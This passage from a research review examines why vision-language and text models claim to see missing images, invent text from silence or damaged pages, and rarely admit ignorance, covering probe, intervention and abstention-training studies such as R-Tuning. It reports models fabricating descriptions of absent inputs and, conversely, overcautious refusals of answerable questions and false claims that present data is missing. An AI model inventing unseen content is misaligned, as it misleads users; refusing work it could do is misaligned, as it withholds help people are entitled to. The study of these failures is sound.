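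Models from the same company differ too. GPT-6 Astra reported missing images three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reported them 14.6% of the time, K3 2.4% and K3.1 Pro 8.8%, so newer versions don't always do better. Models from the same company also differed in 2025, when Han, Tong and colleagues asked several models two multiple-choice questions about missing images. Claude Sonnet 4 asked for the image both times, while Claude Opus 4.1 described "an urban street scene with buildings, trees". Of the 32 replies they printed, 26 simply picked an option.

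Some of those 26 came from Kimi K2 and QwQ-32B, which accept only text. Asadi and colleagues regard mirages as a side effect of training on images and text together, but such training can't be necessary if text-only models also claim to see things. These models could have learned this from their pretraining text, or from post-training that taught them to choose an option whenever they are given a list.

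The spread is compatible with the claim that scarce admissions cause overconfidence. Scarcity could set a low default rate of admission, which a few developers may have since trained their models to exceed. The rates of the other 25 models, all 15.0% or below, fit this explanation, but they also fit post-training that rewards answers everywhere. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that images were missing, yet GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on only 13.1% and 15.0% of these questions, which suggests that the default is hard to change or that such training works only in narrow cases.

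### When the reply has a place for "unsolvable"

The same models can look reckless or careful depending on how testers ask for the answer. In *Seeing Is Solving*, Croteau and Heffernan gave six models 376 middle-school maths problems that were impossible to solve without the figure. Each model got each problem three times with the figure and three times without it. Each reply had to include an "isSolvable" field, which the model set to true or false.

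Without the figure, the six models marked the problem unsolvable in 95.4–98.9% of attempts. The rate for o3 was 97.6%, although it had usually answered OpenAI's chart questions as if it could see the images that had been removed.

The field is one likely reason for the difference, because without it the model would have to raise the question itself. The problems may also have helped, because each required a specific answer that is hard to guess from the wording, whereas many benchmark questions offer a short list of options. Croteau and Heffernan didn't run the problems without the field, so we can't separate these effects. Either way, these models could often recognise that something essential was missing, so a general inability to do so can't explain the chart results, at least for o3.

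The result is weaker evidence of whether the models would have volunteered the information in a sentence, because the researchers counted only the value in the field and ignored remarks such as "I cannot see the image" elsewhere in the reply. The field may be enough for software that uses the reply, since a tutoring program can ask for the figure whenever the value is false. A person using a chat window benefits from the field only if somebody has built it into the chat software.

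The type of request may also explain why test results for one company's models can seem contradictory. Claude Mythos Preview reportedly seldom invented the contents of missing attachments, while Claude Opus 5 never reported a missing image in the science test. These are different models, but the tests also differ. A request to summarise an attachment makes no sense without the attachment, while a long science question with a list of options can seem complete without its image.

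### Noisy photos, illegible pages and silence

A damaged input is a harder test than a missing one because the model has to judge whether the remaining information is enough. *MoHoBench*, by Zhu, Duan and colleagues, started with 12,158 questions that the accompanying photos can't answer. Some needed outside knowledge, some were too vague, and some had false premises, such as how the elephants in a photo of rocky ground keep warm in a blizzard. On average, the 28 models declined to answer 21.3% of the time.

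That average is lower than it would be on a fair sample of unanswerable questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. About a third of the questions call for subjective or philosophical judgements, such as whether the photo evokes the interconnectedness of living things. A model can offer an opinion on that without falsely claiming to have seen something.

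The researchers next damaged 250 of the photos and repeated 1,000 questions with five models. Adding random specks reduced how often every model declined to answer, by 1.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the contrast had mixed effects, from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 4.2. The researchers did not test blur.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the specks leave enough of the picture visible to make models overconfident. Another possibility is that the specks hide the absence of snow, which a model has to detect to reject the question about the blizzard. The model would then decline less often because it had lost its evidence against the question, without becoming more confident about the photo. Simple questions about objects hidden by the damage would better test whether models can detect a damaged photo.

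Fine-tuning on examples of honest replies made three smaller models decline to answer 95.7–98.9% of the time, up from 13.1–28.9%, but their explanations got worse. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score for explaining a refusal dropped from 6.99 out of 10 to 3.10, close to the range for refusals with no explanation. Its performance on a general benchmark barely changed, so it had not started refusing everything. It had learned when to refuse on this dataset, but it usually didn't identify what was missing.

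#### Text that a model can't read

In *Seeing is Believing?* (2025), He, Zhang and colleagues tested models on identity cards, receipts and prescriptions in which software had blurred or covered some of the characters. They sorted these characters by how much a person could still make out. In their example, the word "Beautiful" has a smudged "e" and a covered "ti". The model should read the "e", because a person still could, and leave a space for the "ti".

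Most people would fill in the missing letters of "Beautiful" without hesitation, so this rule is stricter than ordinary reading. It makes sense for the documents in the test, because spelling can't help a reader recover two covered digits of an identity number. A blank space is less clear than an editor's "[illegible]", since a reader may mistake it for an ordinary gap between words.

He and colleagues explain the errors with a version of the scarcity claim. They argue that pretraining contains too few labelled examples of degraded documents, though they give no count, that fine-tuning usually assumes clean documents, and that benchmarks didn't test for the problem. A 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on degraded documents scored about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o at avoiding invented text. This shows that the right examples and rewards help, but not that their absence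 originally caused the errors.

Other studies compare vision-language models with older text-recognition software, which relies less on which words are likely to appear in a sentence. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language models and traditional systems on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When the researchers altered characters in the text, every vision-language model's transcription differed more from the page than either traditional system's did. Models tend to write a familiar word where one is likely, even if the page has something else.

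*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) examines the same tendency in text that contains mistakes, which models may correct without indicating the change. This is harmless on a menu but not when a teacher wants a transcript of a pupil's spelling test.

The usual measure of transcription quality can hide such changes. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, takes its title from this measure, the character error rate, which is roughly the share of characters a transcript gets wrong. Suppose a model transcribes a 2,000-character deed perfectly except that it turns 1843 into 1848. Its error rate is only 0.05%, even though the date is wrong. A transcript with "184[?]" would have at least as many wrong characters but would be much more useful to a historian.

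*Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) tested models on writing that had been cut up or overlaid in ways that people read easily but models do not. The models often produced unrelated text. The honest reply would have been "I can't read this", but people wouldn't write that about words they can read. More candid human writing would therefore not supply the missing examples, because the limits are the model's. Pfau describes this problem.

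#### Words from silence

Speech recognisers make a similar error when nobody is speaking. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, largely from the internet. Users have found that it sometimes turns silence into phrases such as "Thanks for watching", which are common at the end of video subtitles. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran it on about 13,000 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. This happened more often with speakers whose recordings had longer stretches without speech.

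Whisper's developers trained it to output a special marker when a clip contains no speech, the equivalent of "I hear nothing". It still sometimes produces sentences for silent clips, likely because subtitles in its training data don't always match the sound. If "Thanks for watching" appears over a silent closing shot, the data pairs silence with a sentence, which works against the examples that pair silence with the marker.

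### Reporting data as missing when it is there

Encouraging models to report gaps can also make them report gaps that do not exist. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, measured both missed gaps and false reports of gaps in the same task. A separate program predicted whether a patient with mild memory problems would develop Alzheimer's disease, and a language model turned the results into a short report for a doctor. Kamalov hid the results of different combinations of four costly tests: an MRI scan, a brain scan for amyloid protein, a spinal fluid analysis and a genetic test. The language models received numbers and labels rather than scans, so the study tests informational inability.

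When the prompt listed the available data but not the missing tests, three open-weight Qwen2.5 models acknowledged the missing tests 48% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 90% of the time. When the prompt also named the missing tests and instructed the models to mention them, the Qwen models' rate rose to 88%, and they were about twenty times less likely to cite a missing test as evidence.

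The same instruction made the Qwen models more likely to report available data as missing. They did so in 1.0% of reports with the instruction and 0.46% without it. Kamalov's software found 141 such errors across all 38,400 of the Qwen models' reports. The error rate was 3.0% among reports based on complete data and 0.19% among the rest. Larger models made the error less often, with the rate falling from 0.69% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 0.12% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

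The true rates are probably higher, because the software searched only for particular ways of saying that data was unavailable. Kamalov treats its counts as lower bounds. In a sample of 50 reports that another AI model annotated and a doctor checked, 12 were based on complete data, and four of those 12 contained a false claim that something was missing. The sample is small, and most of it came from the prompt that produced the most errors.

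A prompt that asks what is missing seems to imply that something is, much as "Number of attachments: 1" implies an image. In both cases the model supplies what the wording leads a reader to expect, so the high rates in the maths test call for caution. The models that marked nearly every problem unsolvable without its figure also did so in 6.7–31.7% of attempts when the figure was there. Grok 4 had the highest rate both with the figure and without it. Some of the refusals with the figure present may have been honest, because a model that can't make out a diagram is right to decline, but others withheld help that the model could have given.

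However, the trade-off varies with the model and the output format. OpenAI's o4-mini declined 96.1% of the time without the figure and only 10.7% of the time with it, and it also solved the most problems. In the dementia study, a template with a separate field for unavailable data, where the model could enter "none", reduced the detected false reports to zero. The Qwen models still acknowledged 85% of the tests that really were missing.

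## What models register internally but do not say

OpenAI's o3 usually answered as if it could see missing charts, but it flagged missing maths figures when the reply had a field for doing so. A model that answers as if it can see a missing input may not register internally that the input is missing, or it may register this but not report it. More examples of people admitting that they can't see something might fix the second problem but can't fix the first. Replies alone can't show which explanation is right, so researchers have examined the probabilities and internal activity behind them.

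### Perplexity and probes

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It comes from the same −log P that pretraining lowers. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30. Text that resembles the training data has low perplexity. Odd vocabulary and rare names raise it as readily as false claims do.

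A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Researchers run the model on labelled examples, such as 500 photos and 500 blank images, record the activations h at one layer, and train the probe to predict the labels from them. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, and classifies an image as blank if the total is above zero. If the probe also classifies new images correctly, the activations contain the distinction between photos and blank images in a form that is easy to extract.

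But researchers add the probe themselves, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the same information. A digital photo often records which camera took it, and a program can read that record perfectly, but the record doesn't affect what people see in the picture. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the reply changes.

### A model trained on courteous ignorance

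*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* comes closest to a controlled test of how training text affects a model's admissions of ignorance. The researchers trained a model with 318 million parameters from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language that Chinese writers used until the early 20th century. The collection included histories, Confucian and Buddhist works, medical books and about 345,000 poems. Texts of that age contain no chatbot disclaimers, and the model had no post-training, so it learned its habits only from these texts. Classical Chinese also has many set phrases for "I do not know". If models failed to admit ignorance only because their training text lacked such phrases, this model should have done better than most.

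The researchers wrote three sets of 92 prompts. The first set described real events, such as the Han general Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi. The second described invented events, such as a Tang emperor sending an army to conquer the Arab Empire. The third added an invented detail to a real event. In one, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and presents the art of flying. Average perplexity was 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for invented events (2.39 times the average for real events) and 132.8 for the mixtures (4.24 times).

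To measure expressed doubt, the researchers generated 30 to 50 replies to each prompt and counted phrases such as "do not know" and "have not heard". These appeared in 8.3% of replies to familiar questions but only 3.5% of replies to unfamiliar ones. The researchers attribute this to the polite professions of ignorance mentioned earlier, which ministers in the books make before giving long answers. The model had learned to use the formula in familiar exchanges like these. When asked what the internet was, it wrote about manufacturing in the style of a Qing official, and when asked whether a cat could be emperor, it answered yes.

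The researchers ran similar tests on existing English and Japanese models that had also had no post-training.

| Models | Training text | Perplexity of invented history relative to real | Doubt phrases, familiar questions | Doubt phrases, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese, 318 million parameters | Classical books and poems | 2.39 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| Four GPT-2 models (English), 124 million to 1.56 billion | Web pages linked from Reddit | 1.70–2.51 | 2.7–5.7% | 3.7–4.7% |
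| Three rinna models (Japanese), 110 million to 1.3 billion | Wikipedia and web text | 0.55–1.57 | 0–0.7% | 0–0.7% |

Only the largest Japanese model assigned lower probability to invented history than to real history. No model in any language expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. The largest GPT-2 model gave the population of Mars as 6.6 billion.

These results count against the simplest version of the remedy claim, but not the version based on conditional rates. A model can learn from many professions of ignorance and still produce them in the wrong places. In these books, the formula was associated more with rank and manners than with missing knowledge, and a good predictor should reproduce that pattern. Adding text with such phrases should help only if the people in it use them when they don't know.

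The evidence has several weaknesses. The figures of 8.3% and 3.5% are averages over seven checkpoints that are not independent, because they come from one training run, and the researchers call the difference suggestive. Their counts include hedges, such as "perhaps" in English, as well as admissions. They asked the GPT-2 models only 30 questions and the Japanese models only ten. All the models are tiny by current standards. The three collections differ in language, size and genre, so the frequency of the formulas may not explain the differences in doubt. A cleaner experiment would train one model on a set of books and another on the same books with the courteous formulas removed.

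The paper concludes that saying "I don't know" requires an explicit training signal such as RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, post-training that uses raters' preferences). But the researchers didn't train any model with RLHF, so their data show only that pretraining wasn't enough for these models, not what would have been enough.

The perplexity result is also weaker evidence than the phrase "internal knowledge" suggests. The wording for Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi appears 40 times in the collection, while the wording for attacking the Arab Empire never appears, so familiarity with short phrases could produce much of the gap. Prompts about invented history also had a much lower perplexity (74.7) than a general set of Classical Chinese prompts (229). A model that admitted ignorance whenever perplexity was high would therefore do so on many ordinary prompts before it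 did so on an invented battle. The signal appears only when researchers compare matched prompts, and a model answering a single question has no matched prompt to compare.

#### Names the model has never met

Larger base models contain a cleaner signal. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) studied the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. These models were trained only on the Pile, so the researchers could check which names appeared in the training text. In their samples, the typical real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times, depending on the kind of fact, and the typical invented name appeared at most twice.

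A linear probe on the last token of a name could tell real names from invented ones. In models with more than two billion parameters, its AUROC was above 0.9. AUROC here is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen real name higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

Someone who doesn't know where a cyclist was born can say something true but vague, such as "in his home country". The researchers call this a Gricean retreat, after Grice's maxims. The models rarely retreated, instead naming a specific place whether the cyclist was real or invented. The larger models gave more probability to a wrong place than to a true but vague phrase, while the smallest models did the reverse.

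Srinivas and colleagues suggest that larger models favor specific answers because online text, such as news and Wikipedia, is usually specific. This is a form of reporting bias, like the one already described for birthdays. But awkward wording may explain part of the result, since few people would write that a cyclist "was born in a region in his country" even if that were all they knew.

### Blank images that register

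Unfamiliar names test how models handle missing knowledge. To test how they handle missing pictures, Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine open-weight vision-language models 1,000 questions each, replacing every photo with a black rectangle. They counted a model as registering the blank if the rectangle made a sentence such as "The image is completely black" at least 4.5 times as probable per token. They also measured how much the blank changed the model's probabilities for the words of its reply, and recorded whether the model refused or invented an answer.

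In 28.1% of the 9,000 cases, the model registered the blank, which changed the probabilities, but it still invented an answer. In 47.8%, it registered the blank and refused or reported the problem. In another 18.6%, it registered the blank but this hardly affected the probabilities, and in 5.6% it didn't register the blank.

| Model | Invented an answer, all cases | Blank registered and mattered, model still answered | Blank registered and mattered, model refused |
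|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.9% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% | 3.9% | 92.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2% | 4.3% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 40.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 25.5% | 46.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.8% | 34.3% | 44.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.6% | 40.2% | 18.4% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 71.8% | 8.1% |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 31.9% | 0.1% |

In earlier versions of the paper, Hong and Quan reported 75.9% instead of 28.1%. They had compared the probability of the model's own reply with that of a stock refusal. A model's own reply is nearly always more probable, even when it is itself a refusal, so the old method counted 4,299 refusals as invented answers. Hong and Quan have withdrawn the earlier claim.

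A lack of admissions in human writing does not easily explain the gap between Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. Hong and Quan suspect that post-training changed, though they can't rule out other differences between the generations. They also report that larger models of the same generation invent answers more often, but their figures support this only for Llama, where the rate rose from 45.8% in the 11-billion-parameter version to 76.4% in the 90-billion one. In Qwen2.5-VL, the share of cases where the model registered the blank but still answered rose with size, while invented answers became less common overall.

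#### What "registers" means

A linear probe distinguished blank images from photos with at least 99% accuracy in all nine models. That includes Molmo2-4B, which invented an answer almost every time, so a model can encode the difference and still almost never mention it. In eight of the models, the probe was this accurate from the first layer, before the language component had done much processing. A black rectangle produces very different numbers from a photo, and the difference persists unless something removes it. The probe shows that the information is present in the model but, as Hong and Quan say, not that it influences the decision to answer.

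The test based on sentence probabilities is closer to behaviour, but it is easy to pass. Suppose "The image is completely black" is six tokens long and has a probability of one in ten billion when the photo is present. A 4.5-fold increase per token multiplies that by about 8,000, to roughly one in a million. The test would count the blank as registered, even though the model would almost never write the sentence.

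Readers usually can't detect the problem from the replies. Two annotators who didn't know the scores examined a sample. Of the 25 replies they agreed on from the group where the blank had registered and the model still answered, 20 answered directly with no hint that anything was wrong.

A black rectangle isn't the same as a failed upload, either, because a failed upload may leave no blank for the model to register.

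#### Answering as if the photo weren't there

A model can also receive a good image and answer as it would have without one. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for internal signs of this. They ran each question with and without its image. If the two answers agreed and used similar wording, they labelled the reply given with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it couldn't answer without the image, they labelled that reply "non-mirage". They then reworded questions slightly to find pairs with the same image and meaning but opposite labels, and trained probes on those pairs.

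On radiology questions, linear probes of the activations passed between layers were 75% accurate for the small model Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 50% for random guessing. A classifier given only the words of the replies scored 62% and 59%, so the activations seem to contain information that the wording doesn't. On the two other benchmarks, the probes beat the word-only classifier by about 1 to 12 percentage points.

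Another probe used the difference between activations with and without the image and reached 96–97% on radiology questions. That figure may reflect the labels more than the model, since the researchers assigned the labels by comparing the model's answers in those same two conditions. The labels are also imperfect, because a model that would guess "no fracture" without an X-ray gets the mirage label even when it correctly reads "no fracture" from the X-ray.

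Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model ignores the image and works out an answer from clues in the question. In the other, it behaves as though it had constructed a false image. The probes worked best on radiology questions, whose wording gives few clues, and the researchers take this as a sign that false images dominate there. The distinction resembles Asadi and colleagues' suggestion that a model told to guess behaves differently from one that assumes an image exists. If the distinction is right, removing guessable questions from training would reduce only the mirages that come from textual clues. But the researchers call it a hypothesis and their evidence correlational. They didn't alter the activations to see whether the mirages changed.

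### Confidence in damaged photos

A model given a damaged photo needs to register how much it can still make out. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared two possible signals in Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM: the confidence the model stated when asked, and the average probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. Each model had to choose the right name for a dish from four options, using 100 food photos in their original state and with six kinds of damage at three levels of severity.

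Qwen2-VL's stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% under every condition. When asked for a confidence number in a small pilot, SmolVLM gave one in only one of five attempts. On undamaged photos, Qwen2-VL named 99 of the 100 dishes correctly, so its AUROC scores for separating right answers from wrong ones depend on the ranking of a single mistake. Those scores were 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token probability.

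Conditions with more mistakes provide better evidence. On the photos with the worst motion blur, glare or loss of resolution, Qwen2-VL made 7 to 13 mistakes per hundred, and token probability scored 0.91–0.96, compared with 0.50–0.69 for stated confidence. This supports the claim in the title, at least for photos the model could usually read.

The signal failed on the darkest photos. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its stated confidence was still 87%. Its average token probability fell by less than six percentage points, and the AUROC dropped to 0.62, which Ferdous could not distinguish from chance. SmolVLM failed in the same way. On these photos, the models seem to lack both a usable confidence signal and the habit of expressing one. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the photo reaches the model.

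Token probability measures how strongly a model favours one answer, whatever the reason. A model can favour "ramen" because it sees noodles or because "ramen" is its usual guess. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that three models often kept the same answer through seven levels of increasing blur, even when the outlines of objects were indistinguishable, and did not consistently say that the image was unreadable. If an answer never depended on the detail that the blur removed, losing that detail should do little to lower the answer's probability.

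Ferdous's models had to choose one of the four dishes, so the experiment can't show whether they would have declined if allowed. To find out, researchers would need to let the models abstain and, ideally, also alter the signal.

### Changing the signal to see whether the reply changes

Researchers at Anthropic altered the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and described the results in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. They worked with features, patterns of internal activity that each appear in a recognisable kind of context. They first gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, as if it were a base model, and it wrote "Pickleball". When they asked in the chat format which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and wrote that it had no record of a sports figure by that name.

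In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default. A question about somebody familiar, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress them, and the model replies "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the "known answer" features, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated those features in the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Underspecified".

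The same mechanism can explain a bluff. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, although the model couldn't recall a suitable paper. Weakening them enough produced a refusal. The features evidently track recognition of a name more closely than possession of the answer. (Experiments on factual questions similarly suggest that internal states track what a model can recall, not what is true.)

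Unlike probes alone, these interventions show that the model uses the signal. They also complicate the causal claim. Haiku declines by default in the chat format, presumably because of fine-tuning, so it bluffed about Karpathy because that default switched off too easily. Adding more admissions to pretraining might not change that.

The experiments didn't test missing images. If the same mechanism applies, a question about a mole could activate "known answer" features even without a photo, because moles are a familiar topic. This is speculation, but similar interventions could test it. The account is also incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity.

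#### Giving the model a way to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four post-trained models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers. They recorded each model's confidence, then asked the questions again with a fifth option for abstaining. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was roughly ten times as large as that of alternative predictors such as the question's topic.

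They then altered Gemma 3 27B's activations on 500 of the questions. Pushing them in a "high confidence" direction reduced abstention, and pushing them the other way increased it. This suggests that confidence affects whether the model abstains. However, the researchers had found the direction by comparing questions where the model preferred an answer over the abstention option by a wide margin with questions where it did so by a narrow one. The direction may therefore include a preference for or against the abstention option itself, which would affect abstention regardless of confidence.

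The prompt in the second round also warned that some questions might have no correct answer and advised that it was better to be "safe than sorry". Even so, a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained only 4% of the time, and the researchers left it out of their analysis. An explicit option to abstain may let many models act on their confidence, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

Asking models directly about missing information can also fail. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a model saw either a film's plot summary or its poster and had to name the film's genres, say whether it had enough information, and predict what it would answer if it had both. The researchers then supplied the missing half.

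For the typical model, this changed the genres on 70.1% of the films. Across the study's four tasks, the typical predicted rate of change never exceeded 9.6%. The gap may be smaller in ordinary use, because adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change, and the prompt told models that repeating their answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that cue for two models raised the predicted rate for films from 10.3% to 32.0%.

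Javadov and colleagues measured replies rather than activations, so they can't tell whether the models lacked a signal or had one and didn't use it. The task also differs from the maths test, where it was obvious that a figure was missing. A model can list plausible genres from a plot summary alone, so it has to judge how much a poster it hasn't seen would add. That is harder, and a habit of saying "I can't see the poster" wouldn't teach a model to do it.

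### Abstention and safety refusal inside the model

If a model uses the same internal machinery to abstain and to refuse harmful requests, training one behavior may affect the other. To test whether the machinery is shared, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had one prompt that was unanswerable because it concerned something fictional or unsupported, one that was harmful or sensitive, and two answerable versions of the same requests. A typical template was "How can I find the phone number for [target]?"

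They averaged the change in a model's activations between the answerable and refused versions to get one direction for abstention and another for safety refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. Adding either direction to the activations generally made models decline answerable requests more often, with a strong effect in Llama but only a slight one in Gemma.

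Probes trained to detect safety refusals also detected abstention with 80–86% accuracy, but probes trained on abstention detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The two kinds of refusal separated clearly only in the final layers, where the direction for abstention corresponded to words such as "presently" and the direction for safety refusal to words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

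Simpler explanations could account for some of the overlap. The researchers measured activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies. Both kinds of refusal often begin with an apology, and the shared direction did favour "sorry" and "regret". Some of the unanswerable prompts may also have triggered safety refusals, since a model might decline to find a fictional person's phone number on privacy grounds. The researchers kept only sets where all six models refused and answered as intended, so the results don't cover cases where a model should have abstained but made up an answer.

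Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku is consistent with different internal causes producing similar refusals. Features for harmful requests drive the model's safety refusals, while unfamiliar names promote its "can't answer" features. Both kinds of refusal tend to open with "I apologize". The researchers found very few refusal features when they searched using pretraining text alone. They suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning connects these to a general tendency to refuse.

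In Son and colleagues' experiments, models that learned safety refusals first and abstention second lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. Reversing the order largely avoided this. A developer who adds examples of "I can't see the image" to a model that has already had safety training should therefore check whether it starts declining ordinary questions about clear photos.

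## Training models to say "I don't know" to factual questions

If a model already has an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar, training might connect that signal to the words "I don't know". Developers then have to choose which example questions should have "I don't know" as the answer. A human writer's ignorance is a poor guide, as Schulman and Goldberg argued, because the facts a writer knows differ from the facts a model has learned. Researchers therefore usually test the model on the questions first.

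### How developers make the examples

Suppose a developer wants to train a small model on four questions, the last of which is about an invented village. The developer asks the model each question and checks its reply against an answer key. The training target is the correct answer if the reply is right and "I don't know" if it is wrong.

| Question | Correct answer | Small model's answer | Training target | Larger model's answer |
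|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| Which river is longer, the Rhine or the Elbe? | The Rhine | The Rhine | The Rhine | The Rhine |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot | Jane Austen | I don't know | George Eliot |
| When did Little Ambrook's village hall open? | 1926 | 1911 | I don't know | 1934 |

The developer then fine-tunes the small model on these questions and targets, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. After thousands of examples, the model should learn whatever internal difference separates questions it can answer from those it can't, and apply it to new questions.

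The larger model knows who wrote *Middlemarch*, so the third row of these targets would teach it to say "I don't know" to a question it can answer. Targets made for the larger model would teach the small one to guess, as in Schulman's example of the Han Solo film. Developers therefore have to make new targets for every model.

The second row may contain another mistake. A model that has no information about rivers will still pick the Rhine about half the time, so the developer can't tell from a single reply whether a correct answer was a lucky guess. If the developer asks ten times and gets the Rhine five times, the model is probably guessing.

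The method of marking answers also affects which questions a model learns to decline. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), Llama 3.2-3B answered each training question five times. For 40% of the questions in SciQ, a set of science questions, none of the five answers matched the answer key word for word. When a second language model judged the answers by meaning, that figure dropped to 14%. The judging model agreed with a human annotator 93–94% of the time, compared with 63–71% for exact matching. A developer who relied on exact matching would train the model to say "I don't know" to many questions that it had answered correctly in different words.

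### R-Tuning and the answers it lost

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) described an early version of this method in *R-Tuning*. They had three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters answer each training question once. In their main version, every training example kept its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In a variant, they replaced the answer to each missed question with one of 16 sentences, such as "The answer is unknown", which the earlier study had used to detect uncertainty. Only the variant produces abstention in the strict sense, because an answer followed by "I am unsure" is closer to a hedge unless software discards the answer.

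To test whether the habit carried over to new topics, they used ParaRel, a set of short factual questions of 31 kinds, such as where someone was born or which country someone is a citizen of. They trained on 15 kinds and tested on those and the other 16. They split MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, in a similar way. Their accuracy figures for the variant cover only the questions it answered. The results shown here, for the 13-billion-parameter model, combine those figures with the share of questions it answered, so they cover all questions.

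| Test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning: right | Ordinary fine-tuning: wrong | Variant: right | Variant: wrong | Variant: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, kinds seen in training | 66.5% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |
| ParaRel, new kinds | 41.8% | 58.2% | 23.0% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MMLU, subjects seen in training | 43.0% | 57.0% | 24.4% | 18.1% | 57.5% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 51.2% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 15.8% | 51.7% |

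Abstention carried over to new kinds of ParaRel question, where wrong answers fell from 58.2% with the ordinary model to 7.2% with the variant. Right answers also fell, from 41.8% to 23.0%. Some of the ordinary model's right answers may have been lucky, but even the model with no fine-tuning got 34.5% right, so the variant must have declined some questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning.

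For the main version, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On new kinds of question and new subjects, this version beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons and lost the other two. When trained on five datasets together, it also ranked answers better on a sixth. They concluded that abstention is a "meta-skill" that doesn't belong to any one task. A good ranking shows that the model's confidence is informative, but not how many right answers a user would lose when the model abstains.

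Their most impressive figures come from questions that nobody could answer, such as why mice can catch cats or how long an invented creature called the Leogoteo lives. The main version abstained on 87–99% of these, compared with 1–35% after ordinary fine-tuning. But these tests included no answerable questions, so a model that always said "I don't know" would have scored 100%.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* reports a fairer test of R-Tuning, using Llama 3.2-3B and test sets that included answerable questions. The model said it didn't know the answer to 100% of questions about invented concepts, but it said the same for 94% of the answerable questions. On SelfAware, which mixes answerable questions with ones that have no known answer, it said it didn't know for 78% of the unanswerable questions and 87% of the answerable ones. Some of those responses to answerable questions were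 justified, because a model this small doesn't know many of the answers. But it also attached "I don't know" to 71% of the answers it got right. Zhang and colleagues used different models, which may not have overused "I don't know" as much.

### Adding a signal during pretraining

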